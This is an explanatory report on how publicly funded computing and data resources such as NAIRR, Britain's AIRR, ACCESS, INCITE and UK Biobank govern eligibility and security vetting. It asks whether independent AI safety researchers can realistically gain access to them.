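# National research computing and data resources: how access is governed, and whether they can support independent AI safety research

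## What shared national research resources are and why safety researchers want them

A shared national research resource is a publicly funded supercomputer, pool of AI computing or large research dataset that outside researchers can apply to use. Computing programmes give researchers an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computing time for one project, and seldom give them money. The keepers of sensitive datasets give researchers permission to analyse the data for a stated purpose and under certain conditions.

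Supercomputers are the oldest kind of shared national research resource. A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one problem, and most universities cannot afford one. Governments therefore buy a few, place them at national laboratories or university centres, and let scientists apply for time on them competitively. For decades the typical user simulated a physical system, such as a climate, a protein or a star.

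AI computing programmes are newer. They rely on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and run most AI work. They measure computing time in GPU hours, each being one hour's use of one GPU. Eight GPUs running for a day use 192 GPU hours, and four running all year use about 35,000. Programmes may also provide datasets, ready-made AI models, courses and technical help, and some admit small companies as well as universities.

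Controlled datasets hold material that could harm people if it leaked, most often health or genetic records. Many custodians let researchers study it only inside a secure research environment, a computing platform where approved people can analyse the data but not take it away. Rationing matters less for data than for computers, because any number of teams can read the same records, but only one can use a given GPU hour. The main difficulty is keeping control of the data, because a copy can't be recalled once it has left the environment.

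### The main programmes

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the American AI computing programme. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, has led it as a pilot since January 2024. Fourteen other agencies and 28 private partners joined the pilot and lent computing time, data, AI models and licensed software, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF's call for bids to run the programme's day-to-day operations. NAIRR therefore mainly connects researchers with other organisations' resources rather than running its own computer. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), written for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, reports that NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in two and a half years.

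Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has its own supercomputers. The government's guidance page, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, lists two: Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. Public researchers, academics and small and medium-sized companies can apply through routes that differ in size and purpose. In January 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has committed an extra £1 billion to the expansion.

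The older allocation programmes serve all the sciences. ACCESS, which NSF funds, allocates time on American research computers in tiers, with quick approval for small requests and competitive review for large ones. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Its current NSF award ends in 2027. INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme, gives far fewer projects much more time on the department's biggest machines. EuroHPC is the joint body through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers and allocate time on them. Such programmes have long used merit review, in which experts score applications against published criteria.

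UK Biobank holds health, genetic and imaging data from about half a million British volunteers, and researchers in many countries can apply to use it. Although it has no particular connection with AI safety, its custodians have long experience of deciding which strangers to trust with sensitive data. In April 2026 its data appeared for sale, which raised the question of how far custodians can rely on researchers after approving them.

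### How NAIRR came about

Congress took the first step in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NSF to set up the NAIRR Task Force in consultation with the White House science office. The task force's 12 members, drawn equally from universities, government and private organisations, began work in June 2021, held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. Their plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), described an "access divide" in which much AI research needs data and computing power that few people outside rich companies and universities can get.

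The plan put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources, in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years to keep the equipment up to date. Another $55 million to $65 million a year would pay for an organisation to run the system, and $5 million a year would pay for outside evaluation. The NAIRR Task Force wanted Congress to authorise the programme and appropriate the money first, with a pilot running alongside.

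President Biden ordered the pilot in 2023 without the law in place, and NSF launched it in January 2024 for a planned two years. President Trump later revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still operating. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended an operations centre to continue the work.

Members of Congress have been trying to put NAIRR into law for longer than the pilot has run. Members of both chambers introduced the first CREATE AI Act in July 2023, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Committees in both chambers had approved it by September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it went no further before that Congress ended. House sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025, and the House Science Committee voted 29–0 on 25 June 2026 to send it to the full House. As of early September 2026, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025*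 (2025) showed no further action. A companion bill was introduced in the Senate on 29 April 2026, and BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists it as in committee.

Passage would not necessarily bring the $2.6 billion. MeriTalk reported that, under the House bill, NAIRR would run on donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations. That would write the present arrangement into law without changing who supplies the machines.

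In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, to set up the NAIRR Operations Center. According to Bruch, the centre's tasks are to coordinate the agencies, companies and universities that supply resources, build a single national portal, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. Under NSF's call for bids, the centre may not use the award to do its own research, buy or operate the computers that researchers use, or run competitions to select and fund new resources, so it depends on other organisations to provide the resources.

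The award comes to $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force wanted for running the system. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because separately funded teams still carry out part of the pilot's operations. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. "Permanent" seems too strong, because the programme has no statute, its centre faces a performance review after two years, and its funding depends on what money is available.

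### The case for public provision

Safety research is meant to find or reduce harm from AI systems. Much of it is alignment research, which develops ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to check that they do. Another large part is evaluation, which tests models for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. Safety research is independent when the developer of the system being studied does not control the questions, methods or publication.

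What a safety researcher can do with a public GPU depends on the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training. Researchers can also trace the model's internal calculations, retrain it, or remove its safeguards to see what behavior they prevented, all of which requires GPUs. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are usually available only through their developers. Access is often over an API, which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. The model runs on the developer's chips, and an outside researcher needs an account, money and sometimes permission to use it.

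The argument for public provision starts from the fact that companies build most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them, joint teams from industry and universities produced five, and universities alone produced one. The list is hand-picked and not exhaustive, but selection errors are very unlikely to explain a ratio of 87 to one.

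The private sector also owns most of the world's AI computing capacity. Its share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private capacity grew by 2.7. Epoch AI calculated that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total by the end of 2025. In a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time.

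Spending shows the same gap. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it would spend the six-year NAIRR budget of 2023 in less than four weeks.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) argues that the gap in computing between universities and companies matters for safety because it weakens outside scrutiny. The paper covers 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most computing for their time, academic laboratories built around 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Across 25 subfields of machine learning, the more a topic's abstracts mentioned large-scale computing, the smaller the share of papers from purely academic teams. Academics were moving to questions that need less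 computing and to models that companies chose to release. For instance, after Google published its language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers studying BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

This evidence is a correlation, and academics may have had other reasons to change topic. It is still reasonable to worry that if only developers can afford to study the largest models closely, the public will learn about faults in those models mainly from the firms that sell them. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore wanted governments to direct public computing towards work that companies are likely to neglect. Their list of such work began with the scrutiny of large models, interpretability (working out what goes on inside them), and research on safety and security. The NAIRR Task Force had already named AI safety, auditing, and testing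 and evaluation among the fields that wider access would help.

None of the existing programmes could match industry's computing capacity, but the case for public provision doesn't require it, because it rests on the premise that checking a model takes far less computing than building one. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public machine, has 5,448 chips, each comparable to an Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick. World capacity was equal to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so Isambard-AI amounts to about one part in 3,700. AIRR's planned twentyfold expansion will not close the gap. Stanford HAI found that world capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, and at that pace it would grow twentyfold in about two and a half years, half the time the British government has allowed for AIRR.

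### The case that chips are not the main shortage

Sceptics of this case reply that skilled people and access to models are scarcer than chips. Some of their evidence comes from studies of published papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that accepted papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) used a median of only four GPUs and had a median of five authors. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading conferences on language processing.

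These findings support the sceptics less than they seem to. The typical academic also had about four GPUs available, so the median of four may reflect what researchers could get rather than what they needed. Published papers do not show which experiments were abandoned for lack of computing. The mean in the 2025 study was 46 GPUs, far above the median, which points to a small number of very large projects. When the same study measured processing power instead of counting chips, it found a clearer link between computing and the number of papers produced. It concluded that access seems to confer an advantage, though no guarantee. Citations are also a poor guide to whether research made an AI system safer.

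Large clusters need engineers who can spread a job over many chips and restore it when hardware fails. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that university groups, often one doctoral student or a small team, rarely employ any. Allen and Taufer add that applying for computing time takes work, which falls on academics who also teach. Free computing therefore tends to go to institutions that have the staff and time to apply for it and use it. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the national systems' users and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

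The sceptics are right about part of the field, because public GPUs don't let outsiders look inside a model whose weights the developer keeps. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. NAIRR partly addresses this problem, since its private partners include OpenAI and contribute models as well as machines. Researchers can also study open-weight models, which trailed the closed frontier by only about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These models are therefore useful for general questions about how advanced models behave, though a fault specific to one company's product may not appear in another's.

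### The path of an application

Most programmes follow roughly the same steps in deciding whether a safety researcher gets public computing or data. They first settle who may apply, by country, type of institution and purpose. They then check the person, the institution and the project for security and other risks. Reviewers score the proposal against priorities that a ministry, agency or board has usually set beforehand. Requests tend to exceed supply, so somebody must divide the available hours among the proposals that pass, and a good project may get less than it asked for. Approved projects face further controls, from progress reports on computing time to output checks, the inspection of files before they leave a secure research environment. A researcher who gets the machines or the data may still have to ask a company for the model.

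## Who may apply for computing time and data

Almost every programme gives computing time or data only to researchers at an institution. An applicant needs an employer that the programme recognises, usually in a country it serves, and reviewers do not score proposals from applicants who don't meet these requirements. Money is a smaller obstacle, because academic users normally pay nothing for computing time and few programmes require an existing research grant. The table lists the main rules, with those for ACCESS, INCITE and EuroHPC as of 2025.

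| Programme | Country of project lead | Eligible institutions | Existing grant | Commercial users | Award size | Duration | Cost to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | United States | Universities, non-profits, public agencies, small firms | Small firms only | Small firms with a federal grant | Depends on the resource | 12 months | Free |
| ACCESS | United States | Mainly universities and non-profit research bodies | Not for smaller tiers | Limited | Four tiers of credits | Usually 12 months | Free |
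| INCITE | Any | Universities, laboratories, companies | No | Yes | Hundreds of thousands of node hours | 1 year, renewable | Free if results are public |
| EuroHPC | EU and associated countries | Universities, public bodies, companies | No | Yes, with special routes for smaller firms | Depends on the route | Up to 1 year | Free for open research |
| AIRR Gateway | United Kingdom | Universities, health service bodies, charities, non-profits, companies | No | Yes | Up to 10,000 GPU hours | 3 months | Free, but non-academics share project costs |
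| AIRR Rapid Access | United Kingdom | Small and medium-sized firms | No | Yes | Up to 20,000 GPU hours | 3 months | Free, but firms share project costs |
| AIRR Open Access (closed 17 July 2026) | United Kingdom | Universities, firms, public bodies, others | No | Yes | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | 6 or 12 months | Free, but non-academics share project costs |
| UK Biobank | Any | Research institutions, including companies | No | Yes, for health research | Data for the approved project | 3 years | Access and computing fees |

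### The American and European programmes

The NAIRR pilot opened its call for proposals on 6 May 2024 and planned to accept them until the pilot ended or the resources ran out, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The project lead must work in the United States at a university, non-profit, public agency or federally funded research centre. Startups and small businesses qualify only if they have federal grants, and large companies do not qualify. Proposals are three pages plus references. Applicants who meet these requirements may still be ineligible for some resources, because partners can set their own rules for those they lend, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, also describes a smaller start-up award that gives up to three months on one resource after a review of two weeks or less.

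ACCESS also requires a project lead at an American institution, but graduate students can lead requests in its smallest tier. It awards credits, which researchers exchange for time on a machine that suits their work. This makes it a good place to start for someone who has never used a national system.

Project leaders from any country may apply to INCITE, but only for work that needs the Department of Energy's largest machines. INCITE measures awards in node hours, where a node is a unit of the machine that holds several GPUs. Companies may also apply, but they pay the full cost if they want to keep the results private. A small safety group would be eligible but would have little chance, because applicants must show that their software already runs well on a very large number of processors.

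EuroHPC is open to applicants from the European Union and from countries associated with the EU programmes that fund it. It has added routes that give AI startups and smaller firms computing time faster than its scientific calls do.

### AIRR's routes in 2026

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, handles applications to AIRR. Two routes, Gateway and Rapid Access, have no closing date. Gateway is meant for first-time users and for people testing their code before they request more computing time, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Rapid Access is for UKRI-vetted small and medium-sized firms developing an AI product that is not yet on the market. On 15 October 2026 UKRI removed Dawn from both routes and added Zenith, a new machine at Cambridge.

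A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU hours over three months is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously. The typical academic in the survey that Allen and Taufer cite could already use about four, so Gateway roughly doubles their computing for those three months. A Rapid Access award is enough for about nine GPUs. Under either award, a project that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%.

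Under British subsidy law, businesses and other non-academic bodies must also show that the computing time makes up only part of the project's total cost. Universities are exempt. For a small organisation, the limit is 70% for feasibility studies and industrial research, and 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a product. The organisation must cover the rest, so for every £10,000 of computing time it must put at least £4,300 of its own into the project, or about £12,200 for experimental development. Salaries normally count, so an organisation with even one paid researcher could probably meet the condition.

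Open Access was the route for large projects. Its smallest award was enough to run about 11 GPUs continuously for six months, and its largest was enough to run 160 for a year. According to the government's guidance, *AI open access call* (2026), the whole call had a budget of about 8 million GPU hours, of which five projects of the largest size would have used 7 million. Academic leads had to be employed as lecturers or at an equivalent level. According to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, each person could lead only one application, and research software engineers could lead on the same terms as other academics. The call's priority subjects were all in AI for science.

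It closed on 17 July 2026, and nothing has replaced it for universities. The same day, the government opened a call for cloud credits, which pay for time on commercial data centres. About 20 projects could each receive credits worth up to £400,000, but only small and medium-sized British firms could apply, and they had one week to do so (*Cloud access call*, 2026). By November 2026 the programme's main web page, *AI Research Resource*, listed only Gateway and Rapid Access.

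Startups may also be able to get computing time from Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that offers up to 1 million GPU hours on AIRR to companies it considers strategically important. "Trust & assurance" is one of the fund's focus areas. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* contains both an invitation to apply and a notice that the round has closed, so a company would have to ask whether applications are still open.

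Calls for large awards have been open only briefly. The Innovator route, which offered between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU hours, opened on 7 November 2025 and closed on 16 January 2026. Open Access opened on 4 June 2026, according to the update history of *AI Research Resource* (2025). Academics could apply for a large award during about 16 of the 56 weeks between November 2025 and early December 2026. A university group that missed both calls can still send UKRI several Gateway applications, but each must stand alone, so the group can't combine them into one long experiment.

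### UK Biobank's test of person and purpose

UK Biobank asks whether applicants are "bona fide" researchers and whether they will do health-related research in the public interest. In research governance, "bona fide" usually describes a person with suitable training or experience who works for an organisation that can take responsibility for them. UK Biobank checks the project's lead and the other named researchers. Each institution involved must also sign a three-year agreement on how it will use and protect the data, so that UK Biobank can hold the institution to those terms.

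UK Biobank's epidemiologists review a description of each project to judge its purpose, and UK Biobank publishes a summary of the project on its website. The test has become easier to pass. When access began in 2012, researchers had to name a question in advance and received only the data needed to answer it. In 2016–2017 UK Biobank began to accept exploratory projects, which look for patterns without a fixed hypothesis.

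Foreign and commercial applicants to UK Biobank compete on equal terms with British academics. The rule is based on participants' agreement, when they joined between 2006 and 2010, that researchers around the world could use their data, in universities or in industry, according to the oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026). The custodians also looked for users abroad. In 2019, senior figures from the Medical Research Council and Wellcome, two of UK Biobank's funders, attended a meeting in Beijing intended to encourage Chinese researchers to use the data.

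"Public interest" therefore limits how the data may be used but not who may profit from it, so a drug company can apply. A safety researcher who wants to study deception in chatbots cannot, because that is not health research. A study of whether a diagnostic model fails dangerously for some patients would have a much better case.

Eligibility to use UK Biobank's data has lately been of little practical use, because the organisation closed its research platform after the April 2026 breach. UK Biobank's oversight committee reported in June that the platform would stay closed until staff could check what researchers take out of it.

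### Four applicants

The easiest case is a university group working on alignment. In the United States, it is eligible for the NAIRR pilot and ACCESS and doesn't need a grant to apply. In Britain, it qualifies for Gateway, but no route to a larger allocation is open to it. UKRI also requires the project lead to have a university contract that outlasts the project, which excludes most doctoral students. Open Access would have excluded many postdoctoral researchers as well. Junior researchers, who do much of the work in this field, therefore need a senior colleague willing to lead the application.

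The NAIRR pilot accepts American non-profits that have no grant, so one that wants to test models for dangerous abilities could apply. A company proposing the same research, even one with a public purpose in its charter, would count as a small business and would first need federal funding.

A British non-profit evaluator can use Gateway, but UKRI (2025) reserved fundamental research for research organisations. The evaluator would have to present its tests as a feasibility study, industrial research or experimental development, and share the costs. It could instead ask UKRI to recognise it as a research organisation. UKRI's *Apply to be an eligible organisation* requires applicants to show that they can lead, manage and report on research independently and that their strategy fits UKRI's priorities. A young organisation with a few staff may find this hard. Rapid Access suits the evaluator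 no better, because it is for firms developing products.

Nearly all of these resources exclude unaffiliated researchers at the application stage. NAIRR and Gateway reject proposals sent from personal email addresses, and UK Biobank requires an institution to sign its agreement. UKRI lists "individual research" among the uses of Gateway, but the project lead must still have a contract with an eligible organisation.

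The researcher can get around this by joining a team led by someone at a university, which gives the university a say over the project. In Britain, the researcher can also set up a company, since Gateway accepts registered businesses of any size. A one-person firm with a proper email address and an employment contract seems to meet the written rules, though it would still have to share the costs and pass UKRI's checks on organisations. Setting up a company would not make an American researcher eligible for NAIRR, which requires a federal grant.

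For a collaborator abroad, eligibility depends mostly on whether they want to lead the project. NAIRR and ACCESS require an American lead, and whether a foreign team member may log in can depend on who owns the machine. AIRR's written rules are stricter. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* states that all projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, and UKRI expects checks on international partners. A colleague overseas could probably advise on an AIRR project, but running experiments on Isambard-AI from another country would be hard to reconcile with the location rule. INCITE would let a researcher abroad lead a large enough project, and UK Biobank would let them lead one that concerned health.

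### Who gets through in practice

A wide range of universities are formally eligible to apply, but about three-quarters of the computing time on American national systems goes to the most research-intensive ones. Allen and Taufer link part of the imbalance to the cost of applying, which universities do not recover when a proposal fails.

The three-quarters figure does not prove that smaller institutions are losing out unfairly, since research universities also employ more of the people who need supercomputers. It also ends in 2023, before NAIRR began. But other evidence also suggests that smaller institutions are at a disadvantage. AI researchers and computing specialists at an NSF-funded workshop in May 2024 concluded that many of their colleagues did not know what national resources existed, and that others were uncomfortable competing for them. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Envisioning National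 Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe the most disadvantaged institutions as those with only one or two AI academics, no doctoral programme or little computing on campus. These institutions rarely have anyone who can coach a first-time user. The workshop's conclusions reflect the participants' consensus rather than a measurement, though they fit the usage data.

Geography adds to the problem. Allen and Taufer compared spending on computing research at 146 research-intensive universities. The median university spent $6.1 million a year in states covered by EPSCoR, an NSF scheme for places that receive little federal research money, and $14.9 million in other states. Lower spending leaves less for the staff and equipment that help win the next award, though Allen and Taufer acknowledge that it does not mean worse research. Some NAIRR partners try to correct for this. Microsoft,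 for example, encourages proposals from EPSCoR states, rural areas and institutions that mainly serve minority students. In 2026 NSF also announced a plan for state and regional hubs that would widen access to AI computing through local partnerships.

Britain shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), an account of the government's evaluation, reports that researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects on AIRR in its first phase. That is a wide spread for a new service, but it leaves out most British universities. Most users who answered the evaluators' survey thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. The survey covered people who had got access, so it can't show how many others gave up or never heard of AIRR.

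Regional machines might have served some of those others, but they depend on short-term funding. Bede, a GPU system shared by universities in the north of England, lost its funding in July 2026. Six of the eight universities agreed to keep it running for another year for their own researchers, and outside users no longer have an allocation (University of Manchester, *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers*, 2026).

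The next large change in the United States will come in 2027, when NSF's current award for ACCESS ends. The machines need not close, because NSF pays for them separately, and it has moved users between programmes before, from XSEDE to ACCESS in 2022. But the application process may change. Allen and Taufer want NSF to settle now whether the new arrangements, including the NAIRR Operations Center, will reach researchers at poorer institutions and serve computing research outside AI. Grants are also getting harder to win. NSF made about 20% fewer new ones in the 2025 fiscal year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. The small ACCESS tiers that do not require a grant are therefore more important to researchers without one, and what replaces those tiers matters more to these researchers than the capacity of any new machine.

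## Security checks on people, institutions and projects

An applicant who meets the eligibility rules must still pass vetting, the checks a programme makes on a person, institution or project before granting access. The usual steps are proof of identity and affiliation, sanctions screening, export control checks, a review of foreign ties, and an ethical or misuse review of the project. The early steps are mostly clerical, but the later ones take longer, require judgement and vary most between programmes.

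The organisation that runs the machine or dataset normally checks users' identities. At the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs US Department of Energy supercomputers in Tennessee, new users must verify their identity and receive a token that generates one-time passwords. The identity check can expose a false name, but it can't stop a real user from lending out the token. At UK Biobank, unregistered people accessed data through vetted colleagues' accounts.

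The programme checks an applicant's affiliation by asking their employer to vouch for them. A signed agreement is stronger evidence of affiliation than an institutional email address, but it gives little evidence of how closely the institution supervises its staff.

Sanctions screening checks the names of people and institutions against government lists of those with whom dealings are restricted. Software makes this easy even for thousands of applicants, but the screening finds only names already on the lists.

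Export controls limit the transfer of certain technology, software and technical information to foreigners. They can apply even when nothing leaves the country, because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. According to its *Industry PI Agreement* (2024), OLCF reviews every application's project description for controlled subjects. This review cannot catch a controlled topic that the applicant leaves out of the description.

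OLCF also refuses applicants from certain countries outright. Its policy guide lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024) gives the same list without Sudan, so a Sudanese applicant would have to ask which document applies. The guide also forbids anyone to use the machines on behalf of nationals of the listed countries, so an American could not run an experiment for an Iranian colleague.

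A review of foreign ties looks at an applicant's past employers, funding, government service and sometimes family. It works best when intelligence agencies can compare the applicant's answers with their own records. In the last check, a committee or staff member reviews whether the project is ethical and whether someone could misuse it.

### UK Biobank's procedure

UK Biobank organises its controls around the Five Safes, a framework for judging data access by the projects, people, data, settings and outputs involved. Vetting covers the people and the projects.

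An institution must first show a track record of legitimate health research. It must also operate from a country that complies with international regulations and is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. The access team then checks each researcher's background, and software screens every institution and researcher against sanctions lists before approval.

The Ethox Centre, a bioethics institute at Oxford, reviews the applications, and its director attends meetings of UK Biobank's Access Committee. The committee can send difficult cases to a separate ethics committee or to a panel that represents participants. These reviews are especially important because UK Biobank's own ethical approval covers the projects it accepts, so they don't need separate approval from a research ethics committee.

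The track-record test should keep out sham institutions, though it also makes entry harder for new ones. It is a poor predictor of how an institution will behave later. The Chinese hospitals linked to the data offered for sale in 2026 had passed these checks, and they were real hospitals doing real research. The country test did not exclude them because it is based on sanctions, not on a broader judgement about a government's interest in foreign health data. Such a judgement would be hard to reconcile with UK Biobank's promise to participants to treat British and foreign researchers alike.

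UK Biobank took advice on certain categories of applicants from several government bodies, including the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the Research Collaboration Advice Team. This kind of advice leaves the decision to the data custodian. According to Parallel Parliament's *Genomics*, NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre also run the Trusted Research campaign, which informs academics about threats and helps them make their own decisions about partners.

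The Department of Health and Social Care has since published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2 July 2026), which sets out how government-funded holders of genomic data should decide on access, including what to consider when an application comes from abroad. The Health Research Authority welcomed the guidance's controls on international access in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). Data holders still make the decisions, but outsiders can now judge those decisions against a published standard.

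UK Biobank's oversight committee also ordered a review of the whole access procedure to establish which protections depend on technical controls and which depend on reporting, policy or the law. The review will also consider heavier penalties for researchers who break the rules.

### Department of Energy machines

The US Department of Energy has the most detailed rules of any computing provider discussed here. Its *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order approved on 31 March, applies to anyone who is not an American citizen or national, including permanent residents. It covers remote access as well as visits.

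The department keeps a list of "countries of risk". Under the order, a foreigner counts as a national of a listed country if they were born there, hold its citizenship, or work for an organisation based there. A Canadian citizen born in a listed country would therefore face the stricter rules even if they left as a baby. The order does not apply to American citizens, including naturalised ones.

The main security step is an "indices check", in which the department asks other US agencies whether they hold information on the person. The check can reveal a known connection to a foreign intelligence service, but it gives no information about someone the agencies have never noticed. The result is valid for two years. When a check must finish before access begins, the department recommends submitting the request at least 45 days ahead.

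The table gives the rules for ordinary research on non-sensitive subjects at a science user facility, such as the computing centres at Oak Ridge and Argonne.

| Applicant's country | Indices check | Background information | Longest single approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sponsor of terrorism | Before access | Full questionnaire | 2 years |
| Country of risk | Before access | Full questionnaire | 2 years |
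| Other country on the department's sensitive list | May finish after access | CV | 2 years |
| Any other country | Not required | CV | 4 years |

The full questionnaire asks for ten years of work history without gaps, all publications and co-authors, patents, and the journals the applicant has reviewed for. It also asks whether a country-of-risk government has funded the applicant in the past seven years, whether the applicant has served in its military, intelligence or security services, and whether close relatives work for it. Applicants can answer most of this from a good CV. False statements can bring criminal penalties, which may deter more people than the check catches.

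Foreigners from countries of risk normally need an enhanced review, with approval from an under secretary, before they can work with technologies the department has marked as restricted. Researchers, including academics, who use a science facility outside the weapons laboratories under a standard user agreement are exempt. The weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) are closed to citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran unless the department grants a waiver and certifies to Congress that admitting the person serves national security.

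Individual laboratories add their own paperwork. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), near Chicago, requires every non-citizen to obtain authorisation before using its machines, and asks for a passport number, immigration documents and a CV. This authorisation expires, and ALCF's *Account Sponsorship Retention Policy* requires staff to disable the account of any foreign user whose paperwork has lapsed. The project's lead must approve a renewal. If renewals are missed, a group with several foreign students could have some members lose access in the middle of an experiment.

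Some members of Congress want much tighter limits. MeriTalk reported that on 13 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and 11 other Republicans asked the department to keep Chinese nationals out of the Genesis Mission, its new platform for AI and supercomputing. In their letter, which the Office of Senator Lee published, the senators cited the department's finding that thousands of remote users worked with limited oversight, and asked what the department was doing to reduce remote access by Chinese nationals.

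The US House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), a bill drafted in July 2026, would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the national laboratories' premises, information and technology. That wording seems broad enough to include remote accounts on supercomputers. The bill would also cut off people already approved, though it exempts permanent residents and allows waivers. It covers all 17 laboratories and has a Senate companion, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

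Such a ban could exclude many users. More than 8,000 citizens of China and Russia had access to the laboratories in the 2023 fiscal year, about one in five of the roughly 40,000 foreign users, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Many probably came to use physical instruments rather than computers, and the exemption for permanent residents would spare some. The department opposed an earlier proposal to restrict their access, saying it would significantly affect the laboratories.

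### The National Science Foundation, NAIRR and AIRR

Under the NSF system, eligibility to lead an ACCESS project depends first on where a researcher works, and the eligibility test does not mention citizenship. The organisation that runs each machine then approves requests to use it. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university could therefore lead a small ACCESS project, but would need an indices check before using a machine at Argonne if China is on the list of countries of risk.

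Federal research security policy also covers contracts with foreign governments. A talent recruitment programme is a scheme through which a foreign government recruits scientists. The University of Pittsburgh's *Foreign Engagement Federally Funded Research* lists signs that such a programme is prohibited, including a contract that interferes with a federal award or that the researcher can't easily leave, and sponsorship from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. NSF has described prohibited programmes as attempts to acquire American-funded research rather than real scholarly exchange, according to William & Mary's *Agency Specific*.

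A university can find these ties by comparing what a researcher discloses with published papers and foreign appointments. But the guidance covers people with federal awards, and an allocation usually comes without a grant, so the rules may not cover everyone who uses NSF's machines.

NAIRR combines both systems because its machines belong to different agencies and companies. Two approved researchers could therefore face different checks, depending on which machine each was given. This may change, because NSF has told the NAIRR Operations Center to set suitable security requirements for users, partners and resources while keeping to principles of openness, reciprocity and transparency. NSF also required the centre's leaders to have experience of cybersecurity and research security. A common standard would be easier for applicants to understand, but if it followed the Department of Energy's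 rules, users of university machines would face nationality checks that they do not face now.

NAIRR Secure, the part of NAIRR for sensitive data, is already closer to the US Department of Energy's approach. The department agreed to lead it with the National Institutes of Health, and to keep the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge running past its planned retirement to support it. Summit had a protected environment, CITADEL, which lets researchers analyse health records, other personal data and export-controlled information on shared supercomputers (OLCF's *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021)). When a project using such data adds a member, OLCF staff check the person's nationality, because citizens of some countries are not allowed to see the data.

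In Britain, AIRR's location rule serves some of the same purposes as nationality rules at American laboratories. Projects must take place in the UK, UKRI checks the organisation, and applicants are expected to check their international partners. How well they do this depends on their organisation. A large university may have a research security office, while a three-person charity would have to rely on public advice such as Trusted Research.

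### Safety research that resembles misuse

All these checks are meant to identify applicants who might do harm. Some safety research is hard to assess this way because researchers deliberately try to produce harmful behaviour in a model. An evaluation of cyber abilities tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, usually in a simulated network. An evaluation of biological abilities tests whether a model would give someone useful help towards a weapon. If the model shows these abilities, the results may contain the kind of material that a security officer wants to keep off the machine.

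OLCF prohibits users from intentionally introducing or using malicious software and states no exception for research. Read literally, this rule would cover an attack program that a model wrote during a test, even if the program never left the simulation. OLCF's ban on reverse-engineering copyrighted software could also cover tests in which a model looks for flaws in a commercial product.

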